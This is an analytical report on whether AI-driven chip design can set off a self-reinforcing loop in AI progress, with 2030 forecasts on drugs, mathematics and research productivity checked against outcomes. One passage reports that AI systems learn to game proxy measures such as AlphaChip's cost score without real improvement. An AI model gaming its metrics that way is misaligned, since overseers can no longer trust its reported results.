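Chip research had the mildest diminishing returns that Bloom and colleagues found. For the American economy overall, $\beta$ was above 3. Chip research needed so many more people mainly because chips improved so much, which makes chips a better candidate for a self-sustaining loop than most technologies.

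To add the feedback, suppose every 1% improvement in chips raises the effective research effort by $k$%, because AI gets more work done. The growth rate is then proportional to $A^{k-\beta}$. If $k$ is greater than $\beta$, each improvement speeds up the next and growth accelerates. In theory growth would become infinite within a finite time, but in practice it would reach some limit that the equation leaves out. If $k$ is smaller than $\beta$, the feedback helps, but steady growth still needs more people or money.

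With $\beta$ at 0.2, the condition requires a doubling in chip performance to raise research effort by only about 15%, since $2^{0.2} \approx 1.15$. AI would have to add this 15% on top of what computers were already contributing. Computers have helped engineers design chips throughout the period the data cover, so the measured productivity already includes that help, and it fell even so.

Without a feedback loop, a single large gain from AI would speed up chip improvement only temporarily. If AI doubled the research effort once and then stopped improving, growth in transistor counts would jump from 35% to 70% a year. It would then fall back towards 35% as improvements became harder to find, and would be about 47% after ten years. Chips would end up roughly a decade ahead of the old schedule.

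Faster design alone gives an even smaller gain. If chips double in performance every two years and a company cuts a year from its design time, its customers get each generation a year earlier. Their chips then perform about 1.4 times as well as they otherwise would. This gain is useful, but it does not grow. Performance grows faster only if engineers learn things sooner from the extra design cycles, or if AI also speeds up manufacturing research.

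Chips already speed up that research in small ways, such as by running Synopsys materials simulations on Nvidia's graphics processors. But simulation is only one of the tasks in developing a manufacturing process.

### The tasks that AI leaves undone

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025; not the Charles Jones who worked with Bloom) analyses what happens when AI becomes very good at some research tasks while people still do the rest. His model resembles the speed-up formula used for chip projects, except that research managers can move money from tasks that AI has made cheap to tasks it has not.

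Suppose that AI does its tasks instantly and for nothing, and let $q$ be the share of the research budget that went on all the other tasks. With the strength of bottleneck that Jones considers typical, research becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{q} \times \frac{1}{q} = \frac{1}{q^2}$$

The first $1/q$ is the time saved, because only the other tasks still take time. The second $1/q$ comes from spending the whole budget on those tasks. Jones assumes that a third of current research spending goes on machines, materials and buildings, and two thirds on people.

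| What AI does instantly and for nothing | Share left, $q$ | Research becomes faster by |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the tasks that machines do now | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| All the tasks that machines do now | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| The same, plus a quarter of people's tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
| The same, plus 90% of people's tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |

Improving AI at the tasks it already does therefore achieves little compared with extending it to more kinds of task. For research to become ten times faster, AI would have to take over slightly more than half of the tasks that people do now, no matter how well it did them. Jones draws a comparison with economics, where a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take a person a lifetime, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced nearly that much faster.

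The estimate of bottleneck strength is less certain than the arithmetic. It comes from a study of how people's abilities combine in research teams, and may not apply to machines. For chips, the formula is probably too generous in one respect, because extra money can hire more engineers but barely shortens the months a wafer spends in a factory. For research that waits on test wafers, the speed-up is closer to $1/q$.

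The model also gives a rough estimate of what would set off the chip loop. For small improvements, Jones finds that making research machines 1% more productive speeds up research by $s$%, where $s$ is their share of the budget. If AI gets 1% more done per dollar whenever chips improve by 1%, it would have to take over enough work to raise its share of chip research spending by 20 percentage points to add the missing 0.2. That is plausible. But as machines become cheaper and better, their share of the budget shrinks, because the tasks that people still do become most of the cost. The loop would therefore slow down again unless AI kept taking over new tasks.

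People who expect a strong loop reply that AI will do that. The last row of the table shows the effect if they are right, and Jones agrees that the share of tasks machines can do matters more than how clever they are. That range of tasks is growing. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures abilities useful for AI research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

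This reply is convincing for work that people do at a computer, which includes most of chip design. It is weaker for manufacturing research, where engineers have to make something and test it. AI can reduce the number of experiments, as self-driving laboratories do, but those laboratories have mostly tuned recipes under controlled conditions. Experiments are much harder to run in a modern chip factory, where an error can ruin expensive wafers.

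### From a finished design to more computing

A new chip design doesn't speed up AI until data centres have the chips in quantity. OpenAI's Jalapeño took about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out, and most of its production should come about 25 months after that. If AI had designed the chip in one month, the whole project would take 26 months instead of 41, making it about 1.6 times faster. Three to five of the 25 months after tape-out are spent waiting for the factory to make the first chips.

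Developers then need time to train a model on the new chips before it can help design the next ones. At more than 26 months per cycle, fewer than two full cycles would fit between December 2026 and the end of 2030. A mature chip company may reach full production sooner than OpenAI did with its first chip, which would shorten each cycle. Companies also work on several chips at once, so improved chips can arrive more than once per cycle, but a design team cannot use a model before the chips used to train it exist.

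Supply is a separate problem. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026) summarizes the latest outlook from the International Energy Agency, which expects data centres to double their electricity use by 2030. The agency says that shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are limiting their growth, as are delays in connecting to the grid. A new AI chip needs the same packaging lines and much the same memory as the chip it replaces, so designing it sooner does not increase the supply of either.

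The shortages do make it more valuable to design better chips, rather than to design chips faster. If a data centre cannot get more electricity, a chip that does 25% more work per watt provides 25% more computing from the same supply. The second version of Jalapeño should achieve about that. If memory is the limit, the best improvement might be a chip or a program that needs less of it. AI can help with both, so the loop can work even when the number of chips is fixed. However, each gain is modest compared with the growth AI companies are planning.

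AI could also help relieve the shortages, for example by planning factories or speeding up the design of electrical transformers. This chip-production loop is the slowest of the three because much of the work is construction. Nothing in the evidence on chip design suggests that the loop has started.

### Google DeepMind's two statements

Google is a good place to check whether using AI to design chips speeds up AI itself, because it develops leading AI models and already uses AI to design parts of its own chips.

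Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing and to investment in its organisation.

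That explanation supports the first half of the feedback argument, since more computing evidently did produce better AI. The steady index is evidence against the second half, at least so far. If AI-designed parts of TPUs were setting off a strong loop, Google should be among the first to see its progress accelerate. But this is only weak evidence against a future loop, because AI has so far designed only small parts of each TPU. The evidence is also limited because Google built the index itself, and its points may not represent equal amounts of progress.

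Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic a few weeks later, in an interview published on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) links this to the launch of four Gemini 4 models in quick succession. Frequent releases are a poor measure of progress, though, because a company can release the same improvements in smaller steps.

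The two statements seem to conflict. Part of the difference may be timing, since Google had newer models by late November, but both could be true of the same period. Chip researchers had to increase their effort 18-fold just to keep Moore's law on its old path, so the extra researchers contributed even though progress never got faster. AI may now be playing the same role in AI research, providing a growing share of the effort that keeps progress steady as improvements become harder to find. To test this, Google would need an estimate of how quickly its models would have improved without AI's help, and neither statement includes one. Both statements are also mainly about software, so even a clear speed-up at Google would not show that better chip design had caused it.

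## Forecasts to 2030 and how they are faring

Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI in work that a computer can check and overestimate it in medicine. In summer 2025, the typical expert on a large panel gave AI a 10% chance of helping to solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics by 2027. AI solved one in autumn 2026. A 2023 prediction that AI would transform every stage of drug development by 2026 has failed. Most forecasts for 2030 are still open. Forecasters disagree mainly about how much AI can shorten physical tests and how quickly companies and regulators will change.

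Two groups use explicit forecasting methods. The research organisation Epoch AI extends existing trends in computing power and test scores. Google DeepMind commissioned its report *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) polls specialists every month. The panel has 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts and 58 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events, answered questions about science.

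Other forecasts rest on argument. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reasons from recent progress in mathematics. Two weeks later, Patel interviewed a more sceptical forecaster, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

| Forecaster and date | Method | Claim | Position in December 2026 |
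|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, the US defence research agency, 2018 | Research goal | Software lays out a chip in 24 hours without human help | Met for small designs |
| Gartner, a research firm, January 2023 | Analysts' judgement | Generative AI discovers over 30% of new drugs and materials by 2025 | Missed for drugs |
| CPHI, which runs drug-industry events, September 2023 | Industry report | AI transforms all drug-development processes by 2026 | Missed |
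| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, October 2024 | Argument | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years of "powerful AI" | Not yet due |
| LEAP, August–September 2025 | Experts' median | 10% chance that AI solves or helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 | It happened in 2026 |
| LEAP, August–September 2025 | Experts' median | AI-discovered drugs make up 5% of sales of recently approved US drugs in 2030 | Open |
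| Epoch AI, September 2025 | Trends | Drugs approved by 2030 are already in development | On course |
| Epoch AI, September 2025 | Trends and trials | AI makes researchers' desk work at least 10% to 20% more productive by 2030 | Probably passed at some AI companies |
| US Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Government target | Research productivity doubles within a decade | Due in 2035 |
| Diogo Rau of Eli Lilly, late 2025 | Executive's judgement | An AI-discovered drug could reach the market by 2030 | Likely, on a broad definition |
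| Patel, November 2026 | Argument | AI at least matches the best experts in every field by 2030 | Open |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Personal estimate | Even chance of full automation by 2040 | Open |

### Forecasts that have come due

Gartner's forecast was clearly wrong if "new drugs" means approved ones, since regulators have approved no AI-designed drugs. It was also wrong if drugs in trials count. A 2026 analysis found 117 AI-enabled drugs in human trials, while BIO's study of the previous decade followed about 9,700 drug projects. For materials, whether the forecast was right depends on what counts as discovery. GNoME listed several times as many stable crystals as were previously known, but chemists have made very few of them.

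*CPHI Annual Report predicts AI to transform all processes in drug development* (BioPharma Boardroom, 2023) describes two predictions CPHI made in 2023. The one for 2026 was too vague to score exactly, but AI does not appear to have transformed all processes in drug development by 2025, when the median length of clinical development was still 10 years and the gaps between trials had grown.

The other prediction appears in two versions. The weaker one is that within ten years, over half of approved drugs will involve AI in their development or manufacturing. This could come true even if AI designed none of them, because a drug would qualify if its manufacturer used AI only to monitor the factory. The stronger one, that AI will have discovered and developed over half of the drugs the FDA approves in 2030, is almost certainly wrong. The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year, but the 2026 analysis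 found only eight AI-enabled drugs that had completed Phase 2, and a drug typically needs more than four years after that for Phase 3 and review.

Questions on forecasting sites have been more modest. In June 2025 the drug company Roche asked users of Good Judgment Open (2025) how many of Insilico's AI-identified drugs would enter a US-registered Phase 3 trial by the end of September. The answer must have been zero, because dosing in rentosertib's Phase 3 trial began a year later.

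Chip companies seldom put a date on fully automatic design. Siemens says AI could cut design time by up to tenfold, and Ricursive wants to cut it from years to weeks, but neither gives a deadline, so neither claim can be proved wrong. DARPA's goal is easier to judge. The agency funded the development of OpenROAD, which Verkor's agent used to take VerCore to a layout within 12 hours. No one has publicly done the same for a chip of Jalapeño's size.

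The largest underestimate of AI was in mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years. Three quarters of LEAP's experts put AI's chance of solving or substantially helping to solve another by 2027 at 20% or less. Many of them thought such problems needed new concepts that current AI could not produce. According to Patel, OpenAI's system has since solved one in 88 hours.

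A common way to score a probability is the Brier score, where $f$ is the forecast and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier} = (f - o)^2$$

A perfect Brier score is zero, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A 10% forecast for an event that then happens scores 0.81. One such score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. But there is other evidence that experts underestimate AI on computer-based tasks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was close to the result on four benchmarks and 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, a test of cybersecurity skills.

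LEAP's panel may be making the same kind of error again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had reached 3.1 hours.

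### AI-discovered drugs on the market

LEAP asked experts to forecast what share of the sales of recently approved US drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs. The median forecast was 1.6% for 2027, 5% for 2030 and 25% for 2040. The middle half of the forecasts ranged from 2.2% to 10% for 2030 and from 10% to 50% for 2040.

The outcome in the next few years depends heavily on one drug, the psoriasis pill zasocitinib. The FDA should decide on it by mid-March 2027, and if it succeeds, it could take a noticeable share of new drugs' sales. It is unclear whether it counts as AI-discovered. In the 2025 survey, one expert wrote that no AI-discovered drug appeared to have started Phase 3, and LEAP added a note that this was true at the time. But zasocitinib was already in Phase 3, so LEAP seems not to have regarded it as AI-discovered. If it doesn't count, the figure for 2027 will probably be close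 to zero.

Rau's forecast has the same problem. Quartz's *Optimism for AI-powered drug discovery is rising* reports that Rau, Lilly's chief information and digital officer, thinks an AI-discovered drug could be on the market by 2030. Zasocitinib could fulfil that forecast within months. If the AI must also have found the target, the best-known candidate is rentosertib. Insilico hopes to have it approved in September 2030, so even a short delay would then make the forecast wrong.

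Epoch AI is more cautious. A new drug typically takes eight years to get through trials and approval, so one that entered trials when the report came out would reach patients in about 2033. Nearly all the drugs that regulators approve by 2030 must therefore have been in development already. This is the safest forecast in the table, because it assumes only that trials will take about as long as they always have.

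Epoch AI also gives a reason for more optimism after 2030. It cites a study that found a median of 28 years between the start of research on a new target and the first clinical trial. If AI halved that time, the path from early research to approval would shrink from 36 years to 22, making it 1.6 times faster. This estimated speedup is larger than the one for rentosertib because it includes much earlier research, when scientists are still working out the biology. It is also less certain, because AI has so far sped up chemistry more than biology.

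For 2040, the superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 45% of sales, compared with 25% for the experts and 15% for the general public. Many of the forecasters who gave higher figures assumed that AI would be a standard discovery tool by then. If every company uses it, almost every new drug could count as AI-discovered even if drugs take as long to develop as they do now, so a high share of sales would be better evidence of adoption than of faster development.

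### Amodei's compressed century

*Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the most ambitious forecast about medicine. It says AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Those 5 to 10 years would begin with the arrival of "powerful AI", meaning systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work on their own for long periods. Amodei thought this could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. If it had arrived in 2026, the forecast period would end between 2031 and 2036.

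The claim amounts to a tenfold increase in the rate of progress. It does not require every drug to reach patients ten times faster, because AI could work on many more drugs at once. But the extra drugs would still have to go through trials. Suppose that AI makes discoveries ten times as fast from the first day, and that each one needs $d$ years of testing before it helps anyone. Progress that reaches patients stays at the old rate for the first $d$ years. After a decade, the total in years of ordinary progress is

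$$d + 10 \times (10 - d)$$

If trials and approval take seven years, this gives 37 years of progress in ten. Reaching 50 would require cutting that time to about five and a half years, and reaching 100 would require cutting it to zero. In the five-year version of the forecast, none of the extra drugs would finish their trials. The forecast is more plausible for basic biology than for new treatments, because basic knowledge doesn't have to wait for approval.

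Amodei anticipates this objection and argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs work only slightly better than existing treatment or a placebo. He also points out that regulators cleared the COVID-19 vaccines within months. The sample-size rule used earlier supports part of this argument, since a trial of a drug with twice the benefit needs only a quarter as many patients. At the recruitment rate planned for rentosertib, finding 80 patients instead of 320 would take less than seven months instead of 26. But each patient would still have to be treated for a year, and side effects that are rare or slow to appear would be easier to miss. The COVID-19 trials produced results quickly because so many people were catching the disease, an advantage few other trials have.

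LEAP's experts expect far less than Amodei does. His essay includes a doubling of the human lifespan, to about 150 years, among the possible results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a survey from June and July 2026 in which the median expert expected American life expectancy, now 79, to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly and 85 if it progresses slowly.

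The experts were more hopeful about tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. They expected 500,000 deaths in 2050 with rapid AI progress and 1.65 million with slow progress. Many doubted that AI-discovered treatments would make much difference soon, because poverty and weak health systems keep the death rates high. Since treatments must also reach patients, the essay's factor of ten is much harder to believe for clinics than for laboratories.

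### A target of twice the research productivity

The US government launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy (2025), which leads it, said the programme would use AI to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade". Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, has applied the target to all American research and development, on which the country spends about a trillion dollars a year, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026).

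Doubling in ten years means growth of 7.2% a year, or a gain of 41% by November 2030. This is very ambitious compared with the record. Research productivity in chips, measured as progress per researcher, fell by about 7% a year for four decades, halving every ten years. If it doubled over ten years instead, it would end up four times as high as under the old trend.

The target may be easier to meet if the government measures something else, such as papers, patents or the cost of an experiment, but it does not seem to have published a measure or a baseline. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank IFP, calls for quantifiable outcomes and for Congress to require clear, concrete goals. Without them, officials will be able to judge the target in 2035 by whichever measure has doubled.

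The first-year figures mostly measure activity. The programme's first cohort has 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026) reports that they came from more than 5,000 proposals. The number of proposals shows that scientists want the money and computing time, but it is far too early for results. According to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), Gil has also had to deny reports that the department is diverting other research funds to the programme. If the department were doing so, Genesis projects could do well while other laboratories produced less, so only a national measure would show whether productivity had risen.

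Gil's narrower goals are easier to check. Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists quantum computers that are not prone to errors by 2028 and commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s. Missing the 2028 date would be an early sign of trouble, but companies were already working towards such machines, so success would not prove that AI was responsible.

AI use in research is more likely to grow than productivity is. LEAP's experts expected about 30% of papers in physics, materials science and medicine to be "AI-engaged" by 2030, compared with 3% in 2022. That would be a tenfold rise in eight years, or about 33% a year, whereas the previous tenfold rise took 37 years. The top tenth of experts expected more than 70%, and the bottom tenth less than 10%. They differed partly because the method looks for AI in papers' abstracts. Some panellists thought scientists would soon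 stop mentioning AI there, just as they don't mention using a computer, so the measured share could fall short of the forecast because AI use had become universal.

A forecast in this area could prove correct without scientists making more discoveries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries "remains short".

### Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040

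Patel expects AI to be as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Those systems would then speed up AI research so much that AI would at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Patel came to this view recently, having earlier suggested on the Limitless Podcast a 60% chance of human-level AI by 2040.

The argument starts from mathematics, where AI went from failing high-school competition problems to solving a Millennium Prize Problem in about two years. Patel thinks AI research suits such systems even better, because mathematicians often want a new theory, while AI companies mainly want a method that works and can test it by training a model and measuring the result. Much of the progress in AI research also comes from combining known ideas. Patel's example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language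 models, which a researcher friend believes people could have invented two years sooner.

Patel also cites METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. This is well above the 10% to 20% that Epoch AI gave as a minimum for desk work, based on a trial of an early coding assistant. But METR's finding covers only well-scoped tasks, and in October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up of its own.

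One critic objected that defining a good measure of progress is most of the work, because AI systems learn to score well on a measure without improving at what it stands for. AlphaChip's proxy cost is an example. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that AI research has several measures that are hard to game, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel accepts that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. The forecast for "every field" therefore depends on fast progress in AI research carrying over to work that is much harder to score.

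Erdil gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. In their interview with Patel, he and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about whether automated AI research will set off an explosion in capability before 2029. Kokotajlo thinks this is more likely than not, while Erdil puts the chance at 10% to 20%. Such an explosion would require the software loop to continue for many orders of magnitude on a fixed stock of chips and real-world data, and Erdil does not think the evidence justifies much confidence that it would. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* raises the related problem that millions of virtual researchers may not be able to do all their work in parallel.

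The 2030 and 2040 forecasts differ partly because they are about different achievements. AI could match the best experts at their intellectual work years before machines did all the work in a laboratory or factory, so both forecasts could be right. LEAP's experts are more conservative than either. Their median forecast was an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AI could outperform most skilled professionals at non-physical work. If that happens, their median date for it is 2050. Together, these numbers give roughly a 40% chance by 2050. However, the experts answered in the spring, before the mathematical results that changed Patel's mind.

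Some of these forecasts can be checked in 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, while Erdil expects AI to beat any game on the Steam store and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

Even if Patel's forecast comes true, more and cheaper experts would not shorten the time it takes for a patient to get better in a drug trial or for a wafer to leave a chip factory.

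### Can simulation replace the test?

The optimists expect AI to remove much of that waiting. Some of LEAP's panellists thought that simulating a drug's effects in the body could streamline trials. Epoch AI expects researchers to spend fewer hours in the laboratory on each target, but it thinks experiments will almost certainly remain an important part of the work. It also predicts that by 2030 the physical parts of research will have advanced proportionally less than the digital parts. A Millennium Prize Problem was solved while trials were getting no shorter, which fits that prediction well.

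Simulation could be valuable without replacing trials. At present 28.9% of drugs succeed in Phase 2. If software could identify half of the failures in advance without rejecting any good drugs, the success rate would rise to 45%, and companies would run 36% fewer Phase 2 trials. Nobody has shown that software can do this. A simple and convincing test would be for a company to publish its predictions for a hundred trials before they began and let others check them afterwards.

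Chip engineers already trust simulation enough to spend tens of millions of dollars on masks, so forecasters disagree instead about whether AI can design and check chips reliably. If it can, fully automatic design could arrive well before 2030 without any change in the law, and the remaining delay would be the time it takes to manufacture the chips.

### How fast institutions change

*AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an earlier Metacast interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, compares intelligence today to horsepower in the Industrial Revolution. More horsepower was only part of that revolution, because farming, transport, law and finance also had to change. On this view, the effects of more intelligence will likewise depend on changes in the rest of the economy and society.

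LEAP's panellists were similarly divided over drugs. Some with high forecasts cited support from both American parties for shortening the FDA's timelines, and the emergency authorisations regulators issue in a crisis. Some with low forecasts expected disruption at the agency to slow approvals, and thought drug companies would need about a decade to change how they work.

Pessimistic forecasts for medicine have been more accurate so far, but institutions can change faster than biology. If companies and regulators adopt the faster trial schedules described earlier, the median length of clinical development should fall below 10 years well before the first drugs from today's AI systems finish their trials.
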